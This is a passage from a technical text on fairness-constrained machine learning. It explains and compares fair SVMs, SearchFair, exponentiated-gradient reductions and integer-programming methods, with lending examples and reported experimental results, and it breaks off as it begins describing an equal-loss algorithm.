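A kernel κ(x, t) measures how similar two applicants are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − t‖²), is 1 for identical applicants and approaches 0 as they become more different. Mathematically, a kernel is the product φ(x)·φ(t) of two longer feature vectors that the computer never has to write out. The score becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ κ(xᵢ, x),

with one weight αᵢ for each training example. Nothing is lost by writing the score this way. The best w is a combination of the training examples' vectors and u, and u is itself a combination of the repayers' vectors.

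Let m(x) be an applicant's average similarity to the repayers in group a minus the average similarity to those in group b. The fairness condition is then

|Σ αᵢ m(xᵢ)| ≤ ε,

which is linear in the weights αᵢ, so the problem stays convex even though the boundary between approvals and refusals can now curve.

At zero tolerance, the developer can instead leave the solver alone and change the kernel to

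κ̃(x, t) = κ(x, t) − m(x)·m(t)/M.

M is the squared length of u. It equals the average similarity between pairs of repayers within group a, plus the same average within group b, minus twice the average similarity between repayers from different groups. (The expanded formula in the paper's supplement omits the factor m(t), but the step before it includes the equivalent term.) If M is 0.1, two applicants with m = 0.2 become 0.4 less similar, while applicants with m = 0.2 and m = −0.1 become 0.2 more similar. The new kernel removes the part of any similarity that comes from both applicants lying towards the same group's repayers.

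### Fairness by dropping a feature

For linear models, there is an even simpler route. At zero tolerance, the condition is

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_d u_d = 0.

Pick a feature i for which uᵢ is not zero and solve for its weight:

wᵢ = −Σ wⱼ uⱼ/uᵢ, summing over all j other than i.

Substituting this into the score gives

f(x) = Σ wⱼ xⱼ + wᵢxᵢ = Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ·uⱼ/uᵢ).

The developer therefore removes feature i, replaces every other feature xⱼ with xⱼ − xᵢ·uⱼ/uᵢ, and trains as usual. Any weights on the new features satisfy the condition. Donini and colleagues choose as i the feature with the largest difference between the groups, which keeps the ratios uⱼ/uᵢ between −1 and 1.

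In the example, that feature is income. The new features are

- years in job − 0.5 × income
- late payments + 0.25 × income.

The average repayer in group a has new values of 5 − 3 = 2 and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. In group b, the values are 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The average repayers in the two groups now have the same values, so no linear model can give them different scores.

The paper's displayed formula inverts the ratio to uᵢ/uⱼ. This appears to be a slip, since the line before it uses uⱼ/uᵢ. With the inverted ratio, the first new feature would be years in job − 2 × income, with group averages of −7 and −1. The groups would differ by 6, compared with 2 on the original feature.

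The shortcut allows the same models as the right-angle condition, but training may produce a different one because regularisation applies only to the weights on the new features, not to the implied weight on income. To get the exact solution of the original problem, a developer can subtract from each applicant's features the component along u, as the modified kernel does.

The result can also look odd, because the higher earner of two otherwise identical applicants can get the lower score. A model with weights of 2 and −1 on the new features, for example, has weights of −1.25 on income, 2 on job history and −1 on late payments. The group-blind model uses low income as a sign of membership in group b, to make up for that group's shorter job histories and additional late payments.

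A group-aware model can satisfy the condition and still let the lender choose the weights on income, job history and late payments freely. It needs an extra feature that is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, so that the feature's entry in u is 1. The feature's weight must then equal minus the score difference that the other features produce. If the other weights are (0.5, 1, −1), the model subtracts 5 from the score of every member of group a. The condition fixes only the offset between the groups, which is the same as using a separate threshold for each group, as the best group-aware classifier does.

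Because the shortcut changes only the data, it works with any method that fits a linear model. Donini and colleagues tried it with the Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The task was to detect cardiac arrhythmia from 452 people's medical records, each with 279 features. The equal opportunity gap between men and women fell from 11 points to 3, and accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. With half the training data, the gap fell from 15 points to 3 and accuracy from 73% to 71%. The models used few features, although each new feature generally includes a share of the one removed.

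### The 2018 experiments

Donini and colleagues tested the fair support vector machine on five datasets. They chose the regularisation setting and, for the Gaussian kernel, its width using ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on nine tenths of the training data and checks it on the rest. They shortlisted all settings with at least 90% of the best accuracy and then took the one with the smallest equal opportunity gap. They also applied this rule to an ordinary support vector machine to see how much the rule could achieve without a fairness constraint.

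The table shows test results for linear models that use the group as a feature. Each entry gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the equal opportunity gap in percentage points.

| Method | Arrhythmia | COMPAS | Adult | German credit | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, chosen for accuracy | 79 / 14 | 76 / 17 | 81 / 14 | 71 / 17 | 81 / 44 |
| Ordinary, chosen by the new rule | 78 / 13 | 75 / 15 | 80 / 13 | 69 / 11 | 81 / 41 |
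| Hardt and colleagues | 74 / 7 | 67 / 21 | 80 / 10 | 61 / 15 | 77 / 22 |
| Zafar and colleagues | 71 / 3 | 69 / 10 | 78 / 5 | 62 / 13 | 69 / 2 |
| Fair support vector machine | 79 / 4 | 76 / 4 | 77 / 1 | 69 / 5 | 79 / 5 |

The fair support vector machine removed most of the gap on every dataset, and accuracy fell by at most 4 points. The new selection rule alone achieved little. Zafar and colleagues' convex-concave method left a smaller gap on two datasets but with much lower accuracy. Surprisingly, Hardt and colleagues' method left a larger gap than ordinary training on COMPAS, even though it sets cutoffs specifically to equalise true positive rates, so the comparison is weak evidence against it.

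On the drug data, including group membership as an input widened the ordinary model's gap from 25 points to 44 but narrowed the fair model's gap from 10 points to 5, as one would expect if the fair model uses group membership to set an offset.

With the Gaussian kernel and group membership included as a feature, the gap on Adult fell from 18 points to 1, and accuracy fell from 84% to 81%. Donini and colleagues also measured Δ, the amount by which the true gap can exceed the linear surrogate, and found values between 3 and 6 points on the five datasets.

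The experiments excluded datasets on which an ordinary support vector machine, chosen by the new rule, had a gap of 10 points or less. This removed several common benchmarks, such as Diabetes and Heart. The experiments therefore cover only large gaps, so we can't tell from them whether the constraint is worth using when the gap is already small.

### Logistic regression with a covariance limit

Zafar and colleagues' earlier method applies the same idea to logistic regression, minimising the average logistic loss subject to a limit on the covariance between group and score. It calculates the covariance over all applicants because it aims for demographic parity. A limit of zero again requires w to be at right angles to a difference of averages, this time taken over all members of each group. The feature-dropping shortcut works here too. As with the linear penalty, the model's probabilities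 no longer estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, so the lender should not use them for purposes such as setting interest rates.

Olfat and Aswani (2017) derive the same constraint differently in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*. They assume all scores lie between −M and M and replace the step function with straight lines that bound it. To guarantee a demographic parity gap of at most Δ, the difference in average scores would have to be at most M(Δ − 1), which is negative for every Δ below 1. No model can satisfy that limit in both directions, so in practice developers have to choose the limit themselves and give up the guarantee. Olfat and Aswani call the constraint "fairly weak".

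To fix this, they match the spread of the scores as well as the average. If Σₐ and Σ_b are the covariance matrices of the features in the two groups, the variances of the scores differ by wᵀ(Σₐ − Σ_b)w, and they limit the size of this difference. In the earlier example of eight applicants, everyone in group a scores 0.5 and group b's scores are 2, 2, −1 and −1. The averages are equal, but the variances are 0 and 2.25, which the new limit would catch.

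However, the limit on variances is not convex. Suppose there are two features and the difference in variances is w₁² − w₂². The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give zero, but the point halfway between them, (1, 0), gives 1. Olfat and Aswani split the expression into a convex part and a concave part and solve a series of convex approximations. They prove that this leads to a local minimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

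### SearchFair

With a constraint on average scores, the developer learns the true disparity only after training. The SearchFair algorithm of Lohaus and colleagues uses that measurement to choose the penalty. It minimises

R̂(f) + λ·D̃(f) + r·Ω(f),

where Ω is a regularisation term such as ‖w‖² and D̃ is a convex stand-in for the signed gap. If ordinary training favours group a, they use

D̃(f) = avgₐ max(0, 1 + f(x)) + avg_b max(0, 1 − f(x)) − 1,

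which is the upper of Wu and colleagues' paired bounds. If ordinary training favours group b, they use the negative of the lower bound, which is also convex. As constraints, the two bounds could rule out every model. As a penalty, a single bound rules out none and only has to push the decisions in the right direction.

The penalty does not take an absolute value, so it keeps shifting the classifier in the same direction after the gap has closed. As λ increases, the advantage moves from group a to group b. Song and colleagues also use a signed penalty, which may explain why too large a λ increased the disparity again in their study of credit records. They trained support vector machines on 120,000 records at a time, and the equal opportunity gap between people under 25 and older people was 12.7 points without the penalty.

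The gap could in principle jump over zero. With the earlier classifiers A and B, it dropped from 15 points to 3 at λ = 0.075 and took no value in between. Lohaus and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in their setting. The argument has three steps:

1. The regularisation term makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with some curvature m. It therefore has exactly one minimum. If D̃ always lies between −B and B, changing λ by an amount h moves the best model by at most √(8Bh/m).
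2. A small movement of the model changes each score slightly, and only people with scores close to zero get a different decision. If the share of people with a score of exactly zero is zero, the true disparity also changes only slightly.
3. Since the disparity changes continuously, it must equal zero for some λ between one that favours group a and one that favours group b.

Linear and kernel models with a squared penalty on the weights generally meet the conditions if the features are bounded. The solution must never be the model that scores everyone zero, and the features must have a probability density. The density requirement rules out purely categorical data, in which many people can share the same features and cross the threshold together, so the disparity can jump.

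The search halves the range of λ at each step. Suppose the gap is 25 points at λ = 0 and −9 points at λ = 1. The algorithm trains a model at λ = 0.5. If that model's gap is −4 points, the gap reaches zero somewhere between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, so the next value is 0.25. Lohaus and colleagues use ten such steps, which narrow the range to about 0.001 and bring the total to twelve training runs. If the models at both starting values favour the same group, the developer has to try other values or another stand-in. The search also works for a nonzero target, such as a gap of 5 points, as long as the target lies between the gaps at the two starting values.

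The continuity argument does not guarantee accuracy. A separate theorem gives conditions under which a classifier exists that is both accurate and fair. It covers scores based on similarity to a set of example cases, and assumes that most applicants are clearly more similar to their own class than to the other. Let μ be the difference between the groups in the share of clear positives, and ν the share of applicants who are not clearly in either class. With high probability, the classifier's demographic parity gap is at most

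μ + (ν + 2δ)/π,

where π is the smaller group's share of the population and δ a small allowance for sampling. If μ and ν are both 0.02, δ is 0.005 and π is 0.2, the bound is 17 points. The similarity measure would have to be nearly perfect before the bound became useful for a small group.

### How well SearchFair works

Lohaus and colleagues tested group-blind models on six datasets and repeated each experiment ten times. They chose the regularisation strength and kernel width for accuracy alone. The table covers four of the datasets: Adult, a Dutch census (predicting income level, grouped by gender), CelebA (predicting whether a celebrity is smiling in a photo, grouped by sex) and Communities and Crime (predicting whether a US community has a high violent crime rate, grouped by its share of white residents). Each entry gives the demographic parity gap on test data in points, with the error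 rate in brackets.

| Dataset and kernel | No constraint | Equal average scores | SearchFair | Error of trivial classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 25 (19%) | 0 (24%) | 0 (24%) | 24% |
| Adult, Gaussian | 21 (18%) | 21 (18%) | 1 (24%) | 24% |
| Dutch, linear | 17 (19%) | 3 (23%) | 2 (23%) | 48% |
| Dutch, Gaussian | 16 (19%) | 12 (19%) | 2 (23%) | 48% |
| CelebA, linear | 25 (16%) | 22 (15%) | 2 (19%) | 48% |
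| CelebA, Gaussian | 20 (15%) | 17 (15%) | 1 (17%) | 48% |
| Communities, linear | 65 (16%) | 12 (28%) | 1 (33%) | 34% |
| Communities, Gaussian | 67 (14%) | 45 (20%) | 2 (32%) | 34% |

The column for equal average scores uses Donini and colleagues' constraint. The covariance limit gave similar results. Both methods worked on the Dutch data with a linear kernel but left most of the gap with a Gaussian kernel. They failed on CelebA with either kernel. SearchFair almost closed the gap in all eight cases.

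On the Dutch and CelebA data, this raised the error rate by 2 to 4 points. On Adult and on Communities and Crime, SearchFair was hardly more accurate than a trivial classifier, so its low disparity there has little value. Demographic parity may not require losing so much accuracy on Adult. Yao and colleagues trained a linear classifier with a steep sigmoid that had a gap of 3 points on that dataset and an accuracy of 80.5%. However, the two groups prepared the data differently, and Lohaus and colleagues dropped several features, including education and capital gains.

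The results for equal opportunity were less consistent. On Communities and Crime, SearchFair still had a test gap of 14 points with the linear kernel and 30 with the Gaussian kernel. The theorem is about the disparity in the whole population, but the algorithm can only measure it on a sample, in this case 1,500 communities. A non-convex method by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan had similar trouble on this dataset and otherwise performed about as well as SearchFair.

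In these tests, the constraint of Donini and colleagues left an equal opportunity gap of 11 points on Adult with a linear kernel, whereas in 2018 they had reported a gap of 1 point for their group-blind model. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the settings. When Lohaus and colleagues switched to the 2018 selection rule, the constraint worked as well as SearchFair on most datasets, but it still failed with the linear kernel on CelebA, and on Adult for equal opportunity. They prefer not to rely on such a rule because it makes it hard to tell whether the constraint or the regularisation produced the low disparity.

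### When a convex method is the right choice

A convex method suits a lender who already wants a linear scoring model, perhaps because staff have to explain each decision. Dropping a feature is a sensible first attempt because it takes only a few lines of code and one ordinary training run. The lender should then measure the true gap on data not used for training. If the gap is still too large, SearchFair takes about a dozen training runs and remains convex. The lender could also use a kernel model, but should not then rely on equal average scores unless regularisation is strong.

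Convex stand-ins for fairness constraints also remain useful in research on solvers. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) compares algorithms on the COMPAS data using one smooth and one non-smooth stand-in, because the original constraints are not convex.

The advantage disappears with neural networks, whose scores are not linear in the parameters. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* points out that existing convex and convex-concave methods either enforce only an approximation of the fairness constraint or do not apply to such models. A lender can still add the difference in average scores to a neural network's loss, but the solver may stop at a local minimum, and SearchFair's continuity proof no longer holds.

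## Working with actual error counts: repeated weighted training and exact optimisation

SearchFair measures the true disparity after every training run, but it still minimises a convex surrogate. Two other approaches include counts of the classifier's actual decisions in the optimisation problem. One trains an ordinary classifier many times with different weights on the examples. The other uses an integer-programming solver, which can prove that its model is optimal but is very slow on large datasets.

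### Fairness as a list of inequalities

Agarwal and colleagues take the first approach. Their method covers every criterion that a developer can write as

M·μ(h) ≤ c,

where μ(h) is a list of rates for the classifier h, such as the share of group b that it approves. Each row of M combines some of these rates, and c holds the tolerances. For demographic parity, let r_a and r_b be the groups' approval rates and r the overall rate. There are four inequalities:

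r_a − r ≤ ε, r − r_a ≤ ε
r_b − r ≤ ε, r − r_b ≤ ε.

Each group is compared with the whole population, so k groups need 2k inequalities. Equalized odds needs 4k, because the same comparisons apply separately to repayers and defaulters. Classifier A approves 47.6% of all applicants, 52.5% of group a (4.9 points above the overall rate) and 28% of group b (19.6 points below it).

The next step is to allow random mixtures of classifiers, like the earlier coin toss between A and B. With a tolerance of 16 points, A violates the limit and B satisfies it, since group b is 13.6 points below the overall rate under B. If the lender uses A for a randomly chosen 40% of applicants and B for the rest, group b is exactly 16 points below on average, and the expected number of mistakes is 177.4, compared with 181 under B alone.

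A mixture's error and rates are weighted averages of those of its members, so the problem is linear in the mixture's probabilities, even if the family contains decision trees or other models for which no convex formulation exists. Here each inequality has its own λ, which sets the penalty for violating it. Because the problem is linear, the game between the player who chooses the model and the player who sets the λs has a saddle point.

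### The algorithm

The developer chooses a cap B on the sum of the prices, a step size η and an accuracy ν. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give every inequality the same price.
2. Convert the prices into a cost of approving and a cost of refusing each training example, and train a classifier on these costs.
3. Combine all the classifiers trained so far into a mixture with equal weights, and average the prices used so far. Stop if neither player could improve on these averages by more than ν.
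4. Measure the newest classifier's rates. For each inequality k, add η times the amount by which the classifier exceeds the tolerance to a running total θₖ. If the classifier is within the tolerance, this amount is negative.
5. Set the new prices to λₖ = B·exp(θₖ)/(1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)) and return to step 2.

The method is called exponentiated gradient after the formula in step 5. The 1 in the denominator lets all the Lagrange multipliers fall towards zero if no inequality constraint is binding.

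For demographic parity, the costs in step 2 follow from what a single approval changes. Let λ_g be the price for group g being too far above the overall rate minus the price for it being too far below. Approving one member of group g raises that group's rate by 1/n_g and the overall rate by 1/n. This adds λ_g/n_g − (λ_a + λ_b)/n to the objective. Multiplying by n, so that one mistake costs 1, gives an extra cost of approval of

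λ_g/p_g − (λ_a + λ_b),

where p_g is the group's share of the examples. Approving a defaulter costs 1 plus this amount, approving a repayer costs this amount alone, and refusing a repayer costs 1.

### One round with 1,000 applicants

In the first round, the Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints are equal and cancel out, so the algorithm trains an ordinary classifier. Suppose this classifier is A, and take a tolerance of 0.16, B = 10 and a step size of η = 0.1. This step size is much larger than the theory recommends, but it makes the effect of a single round visible.

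| Limit | Excess under A | Price in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group a not too far above | −0.111 | 2.0032 |
| Group a not too far below | −0.209 | 1.9837 |
| Group b not too far above | −0.356 | 1.9547 |
| Group b not too far below | 0.036 | 2.0329 |

The net multipliers are about 0.020 for group a and −0.078 for group b. With group shares of 0.8 and 0.2, an approval adds 0.083 to the loss for a member of group a and subtracts 0.332 for a member of group b.

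| Applicant | Cost of refusal | Cost of approval | Cheaper decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer, group a | 1 | 0.083 | Approve | 0.917 |
| Defaulter, group a | 0 | 1.083 | Refuse | 1.083 |
| Repayer, group b | 1 | −0.332 | Approve | 1.332 |
| Defaulter, group b | 0 | 0.668 | Refuse | 0.668 |

Any learner that accepts weighted examples can use the last two columns. Each example's label is the decision with the lower cost, and its weight is the difference between the two costs. The group affects only the weights, so the classifier doesn't need the group as an input.

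With these costs, A still has the lower total, 188.3 against 192.3 for B, so the algorithm adds the same excesses to the running totals again. In round 3 the extra cost in group a is 0.166 and the discount in group b is 0.662, and B now has the lower total, 203.5 against 204.4 for A. If the discount exceeded 1, approving a defaulter in group b would have a lower cost than refusing one, and the example would enter training with its label reversed.

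### How many rounds are enough

For demographic parity with k groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

16·B²·log(2k + 1)/ν²

rounds are enough. For equalized odds, 4k replaces 2k. The number of groups hardly matters, but doubling B or halving ν quadruples the bound. On the training data, the resulting mixture has an error at most 2ν above that of the best mixture within the tolerance, and it exceeds the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. (A further theorem extends both guarantees to new applicants.)

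To keep the excess error below 2 points and the excess disparity to about 1 point, a lender could choose ν = 0.01 and B = 100. For two groups, the upper bound on the number of rounds is then 2.6 billion, but the check in step 3 means the algorithm can stop far earlier. In *Fair and Accurate Regression*, Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) timed a later version, adapted for regression, on data about 1,994 communities. It took about three minutes on average.

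The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round. Real learners such as logistic regression may not find it, because they minimise a surrogate of that error. However, the algorithm calculates the fairness penalties from the classifier's actual decisions, so a penalty rises when the classifier leaves too large a gap, whatever loss the learner used.

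### Criteria that do not fit

Each rate must be an average over a group of people that does not depend on the classifier, such as repayers in group b. Approved applicants in group b do not qualify, because the classifier determines who is in that group. This requirement excludes predictive parity, which compares repayment rates among approved applicants. It also excludes calibration, which requires that among people with the same predicted chance of repaying, the share who repay matches the prediction.

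Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, found a way to include predictive parity. Under classifier A, 42 of the 56 approved applicants in group b repay, or 75%. A requirement that this share be at least 78% looks like a limit on a ratio, but it is equivalent to

0.22 × approved repayers − 0.78 × approved defaulters ≥ 0,

which is linear. A has a value of −1.68 and fails. The right level is unknown in advance, so their meta-algorithm tries many. For a rule that the lowest group's rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's, with steps of 0.01, it solves 80 problems. Each one confines every group's rate to a different band, and the algorithm keeps the most accurate solution. It first estimates the distribution of the data and then calculates the best classifier for that estimate, so the quality of the estimate matters.

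Celis and colleagues tested the method on Adult with the false discovery rate, the share of positive predictions that are wrong. The ratio between the genders was 0.84 without a constraint. The constraint raised it only to 0.85 and left accuracy unchanged at 83%. When they also constrained demographic parity, accuracy fell to 44%, below the 76% that a trivial classifier achieves. On COMPAS their best ratio was about 0.80, compared with 0.98 for the method of Hardt and colleagues. They attribute their lower ratio to a poor estimate of the distribution. These results give little evidence that the method is useful in practice.

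Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, instead adjust a group-aware classifier after it has been trained. On COMPAS and a census income dataset, the adjusted classifiers approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

### The 2018 experiments and later extensions

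Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees as learners on four datasets and kept a quarter of each for testing:

- Adult, with 48,842 people, grouped by gender and, in a separate experiment, by gender and race together
- COMPAS, with 7,918 defendants, grouped by race
- a study of 20,649 law students that records who passed the bar exam, grouped by race
- the Dutch census, with 60,420 people, where the task is to predict who has a prestigious occupation, grouped by gender.

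They tried tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 and compared the results with those of Hardt and colleagues' separate cutoffs. For demographic parity, they also compared them with the results of two methods by Kamiran and Calders. One reweights the examples once before training, and the other changes labels near the decision boundary.

Repeated training matched or beat every alternative, within statistical uncertainty. Separate cutoffs left no detectable disparity but sometimes led to more errors. Reweighting once often left a substantial disparity. For many of the classifiers trained on changed labels, another method was better on both error and disparity. Almost all the methods could reduce disparity without much loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census, which had the largest relative increase in error.

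*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the algorithm to more than two classes and several fairness criteria at once. It reports fairness improvements of up to 92% in tests against six other methods on ten datasets. Zhang and colleagues also train their multi-class classifier by solving a sequence of cost-sensitive problems.

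### Identical applicants, different decisions

A mixture can give two applicants with identical records different decisions, because chance determines which classifier assesses each of them. In the mixture of A and B, chance decides the outcome for at least 21 of the 1,000 applicants, since the two classifiers approve different numbers of people in three of the four cells.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects to a cruder form of randomisation, which makes random decisions for some members of the better-predicted group until its error rate matches the other group's. The people affected are chosen by chance, not because they are harder to predict, and the method harms their group without helping the other. A mixture of trained classifiers is less open to these objections, because chance matters only where the classifiers disagree, and some of them may make better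 decisions about the worse-served group. But when Deza and colleagues examined the mixtures from the regression version, they found that accurate, less fair models had high probabilities and fair, inaccurate ones had low probabilities. The average disparity looks good partly because a few people are judged by an inaccurate model. They consider this lack of transparency a serious concern in legal settings.

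One reply is to choose a single classifier by grid search. With two groups and demographic parity, the extra costs of approval always satisfy p_a·δ_a + p_b·δ_b = 0, so the developer only has to vary δ_a. In the example, the discount in group b is always four times the extra cost in group a. The developer trains one classifier for each value of δ_a and picks the one with the preferred combination of error and disparity. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the test results of grid search were very close to those of the full algorithm. However, four groups require a search over three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation. Grid search is also a penalty method, so it can never select a classifier in a dent of the trade-off curve, such as the earlier classifier C.

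Another option is to keep the mixture small. By a standard result in linear programming, the best mixture needs at most one more classifier than the number of inequalities that hold exactly. In the example, only one inequality holds exactly, so two classifiers are enough.

Randomisation can also reduce error. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the best deterministic classifier under demographic parity has an error of 1/2 and a randomised one has an error of 3/8. The same numbers arise if half of group a repays with a 75% chance and half with a 25% chance, while everyone in an equally large group b looks the same and has a 50% chance. A deterministic lender must approve all or none of group b and, to keep approval rates equal, all or none of group a. A lender who randomises can instead approve the half of group a more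 likely to repay and a random half of group b.

Randomisation can make a classifier treat similar people more consistently. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) considers classifiers that draw the cutoff at random. With a fixed cutoff of 620, applicants who score 619 and 621 get opposite decisions. If the lender draws the cutoff evenly between 600 and 640, their chances of approval are 47.5% and 52.5%. Converting a randomised classifier into a deterministic one can remove this advantage. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses an earlier conversion method that preserved the overall rates but typically gave similar people very different predictions.

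### A use in kidney care

*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion into weights but keeps the penalty strengths fixed during training. The data cover 67,901 high-risk patients in US primary care, of whom 2,817 developed end-stage kidney disease in 2019. The model predicts which patients will develop the disease so that doctors can treat them more intensively. Missing such a patient is more harmful than a false alarm, so the researchers penalise differences in true positive rates between white patients and three other groups. Race and ethnicity are not inputs to the model.

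Each group has its own penalty weight, and each combination of weights requires training only one weighted logistic regression. The researchers draw combinations at random and use cross-validation to choose the one with the best score for accuracy and fairness. They tried scores that weight the groups' gaps by group size, weight them equally, or count only the largest gap. The table gives gaps relative to white patients, in percentage points.

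| Method | Accuracy | True positive rate | Gap, Black | Gap, Asian | Gap, Hispanic non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Penalty, weighted by group size | 95% | 39% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty, largest gap (lowest fairness weight) | 95% | 27% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponentiated gradient, tolerance 0.1 | 96% | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponentiated gradient, tolerance 0.01 | 95% | 4% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
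| Grid search | 40% | 83% | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Weighting by group size closed two gaps with no visible downside. The gap for Asian patients remained large because they make up only 2% of the sample, so they have little influence on the weighted score. Counting the largest gap instead helped Asian patients, but the model then found far fewer of the patients who needed treatment. The baseline gaps are uncertain, since another table in the paper gives Black and white patients the same true positive rate of 38%.

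The exponentiated gradient models are close to a classifier that predicts nobody will progress, which would be right for 96% of patients. This may be partly because of how errors are weighted. The penalised models flag anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, which treats a missed case as almost six times as bad as a false alarm. Nakamoto and colleagues ran the comparison methods mostly on default settings, and the standard version of the reduction weights all errors equally. Agarwal and colleagues' method also allows unequal weights, and using them would make the comparison fairer.

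### Exact solutions by integer programming

An integer program can find the best single classifier, including one in a dent of the trade-off curve. Let zᵢ be 1 if the lender approves applicant i and 0 otherwise. The demographic parity gap is then the average of zᵢ in group a minus the average in group b, which is linear. For a linear model, two inequalities connect each zᵢ to the score:

f(xᵢ) ≤ M·zᵢ
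f(xᵢ) ≥ −M·(1 − zᵢ),

where M is a constant larger than any score. A positive score forces zᵢ to be 1, and a negative score forces it to be 0. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) points out that equalized odds and similar criteria lead to constraints with the same structure.

Solvers use branch-and-bound. They first let every zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is convex, and its solution gives a lower bound on the loss. The solver then creates two branches, one with a chosen zᵢ fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, solves the relaxed problem in each, and repeats. It can discard any branch whose lower bound is higher than the loss of the best model found so far, so tight bounds greatly reduce the number of problems it has to solve.

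Deza and colleagues show that the standard formulation starts with a useless lower bound. In the relaxed problem, setting every zᵢ to 1/2 makes the gap zero, and a large M allows any scores. The model trained without a fairness constraint therefore counts as perfectly fair, and its loss is the lower bound.

Their stronger formulation links the decision to the loss. An applicant with a fractional z counts as partly approved, with a score of zero or more, and partly refused, with a score of zero or less. If f = s₁ − s₀, with neither part negative, the loss is at least

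z·L(s₁/z) + (1 − z)·L(−s₀/(1 − z)).

A repayer with a score of 2 has a logistic loss of 0.13. In the standard formulation, setting z to 1/2 leaves this loss unchanged. In the new one, the split with the lowest loss gives the approved half a score of 4 and the refused half a score of 0, for an average loss of 0.36. Half-approving someone in the relaxed problem therefore now raises the loss. Deza and colleagues prove that no convex formulation can be tighter for a single applicant.

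The two formulations were compared on small synthetic regression problems with 15 to 100 examples. Demographic parity was measured at 41 thresholds because a regression model has no single cutoff. The solver was limited to one hour per problem.

| Average result | Standard | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from bound to best model, at the start | 76.9% | 16.9% |
| Distance when the solver stopped | 36.6% | 4.9% |
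| Time | 2,588 s | 1,310 s |
| Branches examined | 26.0 million | 0.9 million |

Even with the strong formulation, the problem remained impractical to solve for more than 100 examples with this many thresholds. Ordinary classification needs only one threshold, and in that case the solver found the exact optimum within a few minutes, using 500 training images from a sample of 1,000 CelebA images.

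### Using the strong formulation on larger datasets

A developer can also solve only the relaxed problem and use its weights as the model. For predicting students' grades on the full law school data, this took 56 seconds on average, compared with 1,417 seconds for the regression version of the reduction. It achieved a similar or better trade-off between error and disparity, and it produces a single deterministic model. However, the relaxation underestimates disparity, and beyond some point a stricter tolerance has no effect. On the synthetic data, it could not reduce disparity below about 7 points.

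Deza and colleagues then adjust one weight at a time, starting from that solution. As a single weight changes, decisions switch only at a finite number of values, so the algorithm can check the true objective at each one. This search lowered the disparity further but took 628 seconds on the law school data, and it can stop at a solution that could be improved only by changing several weights at once.

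The exact optimum is not always the best model for new applicants. With a single threshold, training tends to leave many scores very close to zero, where a tiny difference in an applicant's features reverses the decision. A gap that is small on the training data can then be larger on new data. Simple surrogates such as the average score avoid this to some extent, because they reward scores further from zero. Deza and colleagues instead add artificial thresholds on both sides of zero. On CelebA, the relaxed problem with 15 thresholds did about as well on test data as the exact solution. It also reached lower disparities than the linear surrogate or Wu and colleagues' convex bounds.

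Integer programming is also useful when a lender has to protect combinations of attributes, such as white women over 60. The number of such subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) starts without subgroup constraints. Whenever the solver finds a candidate classifier, a second integer program looks for the subgroup with the largest violation and adds a constraint for it. Fewer than ten constraints are often enough. The method multiplies each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a very small subgroup can still have a large gap. Under classifier A, for example, group b's gap of 19.6 points would count as only 3.9.

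Němeček and colleagues cite an estimate that solvers become about 22% more efficient each year, not counting faster hardware. Even so, exact methods mainly suit small, interpretable models. Repeated weighted training works with any learner, but retraining a large neural network for every new set of fairness penalties takes a lot of computation, so developers usually update the penalties during a single training run.

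## Non-convex problems: training neural networks

The convex methods require scores that are linear in the parameters. A neural network passes the features through several layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to them, such as ReLU, max(0, t). The average loss is then not convex in the weights, even without a fairness term, and training can stop at a model that only a large change to the weights would improve.

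The network is one of three sources of non-convexity. Another is the disparity term, which is non-convex even for linear scores unless its surrogate is a straight line. The third is a requirement that both groups have the same average loss. Each group's loss may be convex, but the difference between two convex functions usually isn't. Take a model with a single parameter w and the losses

L_a(w) = w² and L_b(w) = 2(w − 1)².

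The two groups' losses are equal at w = 0.59 and at w = 3.41, but not in between. At w = 2, they are 4 and 2. A solver that starts near w = 3.41 could settle there, with a common loss of 11.7, even though w = 0.59 gives a common loss of 0.34. Capping each group's loss separately would keep the problem convex, but it would not limit the gap between the losses.

### Equal losses through a sequence of convex problems

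For linear models, the requirement of equal losses has an exact solution. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, present an algorithm called ELminimizer, which finds the best equal-loss model as follows:

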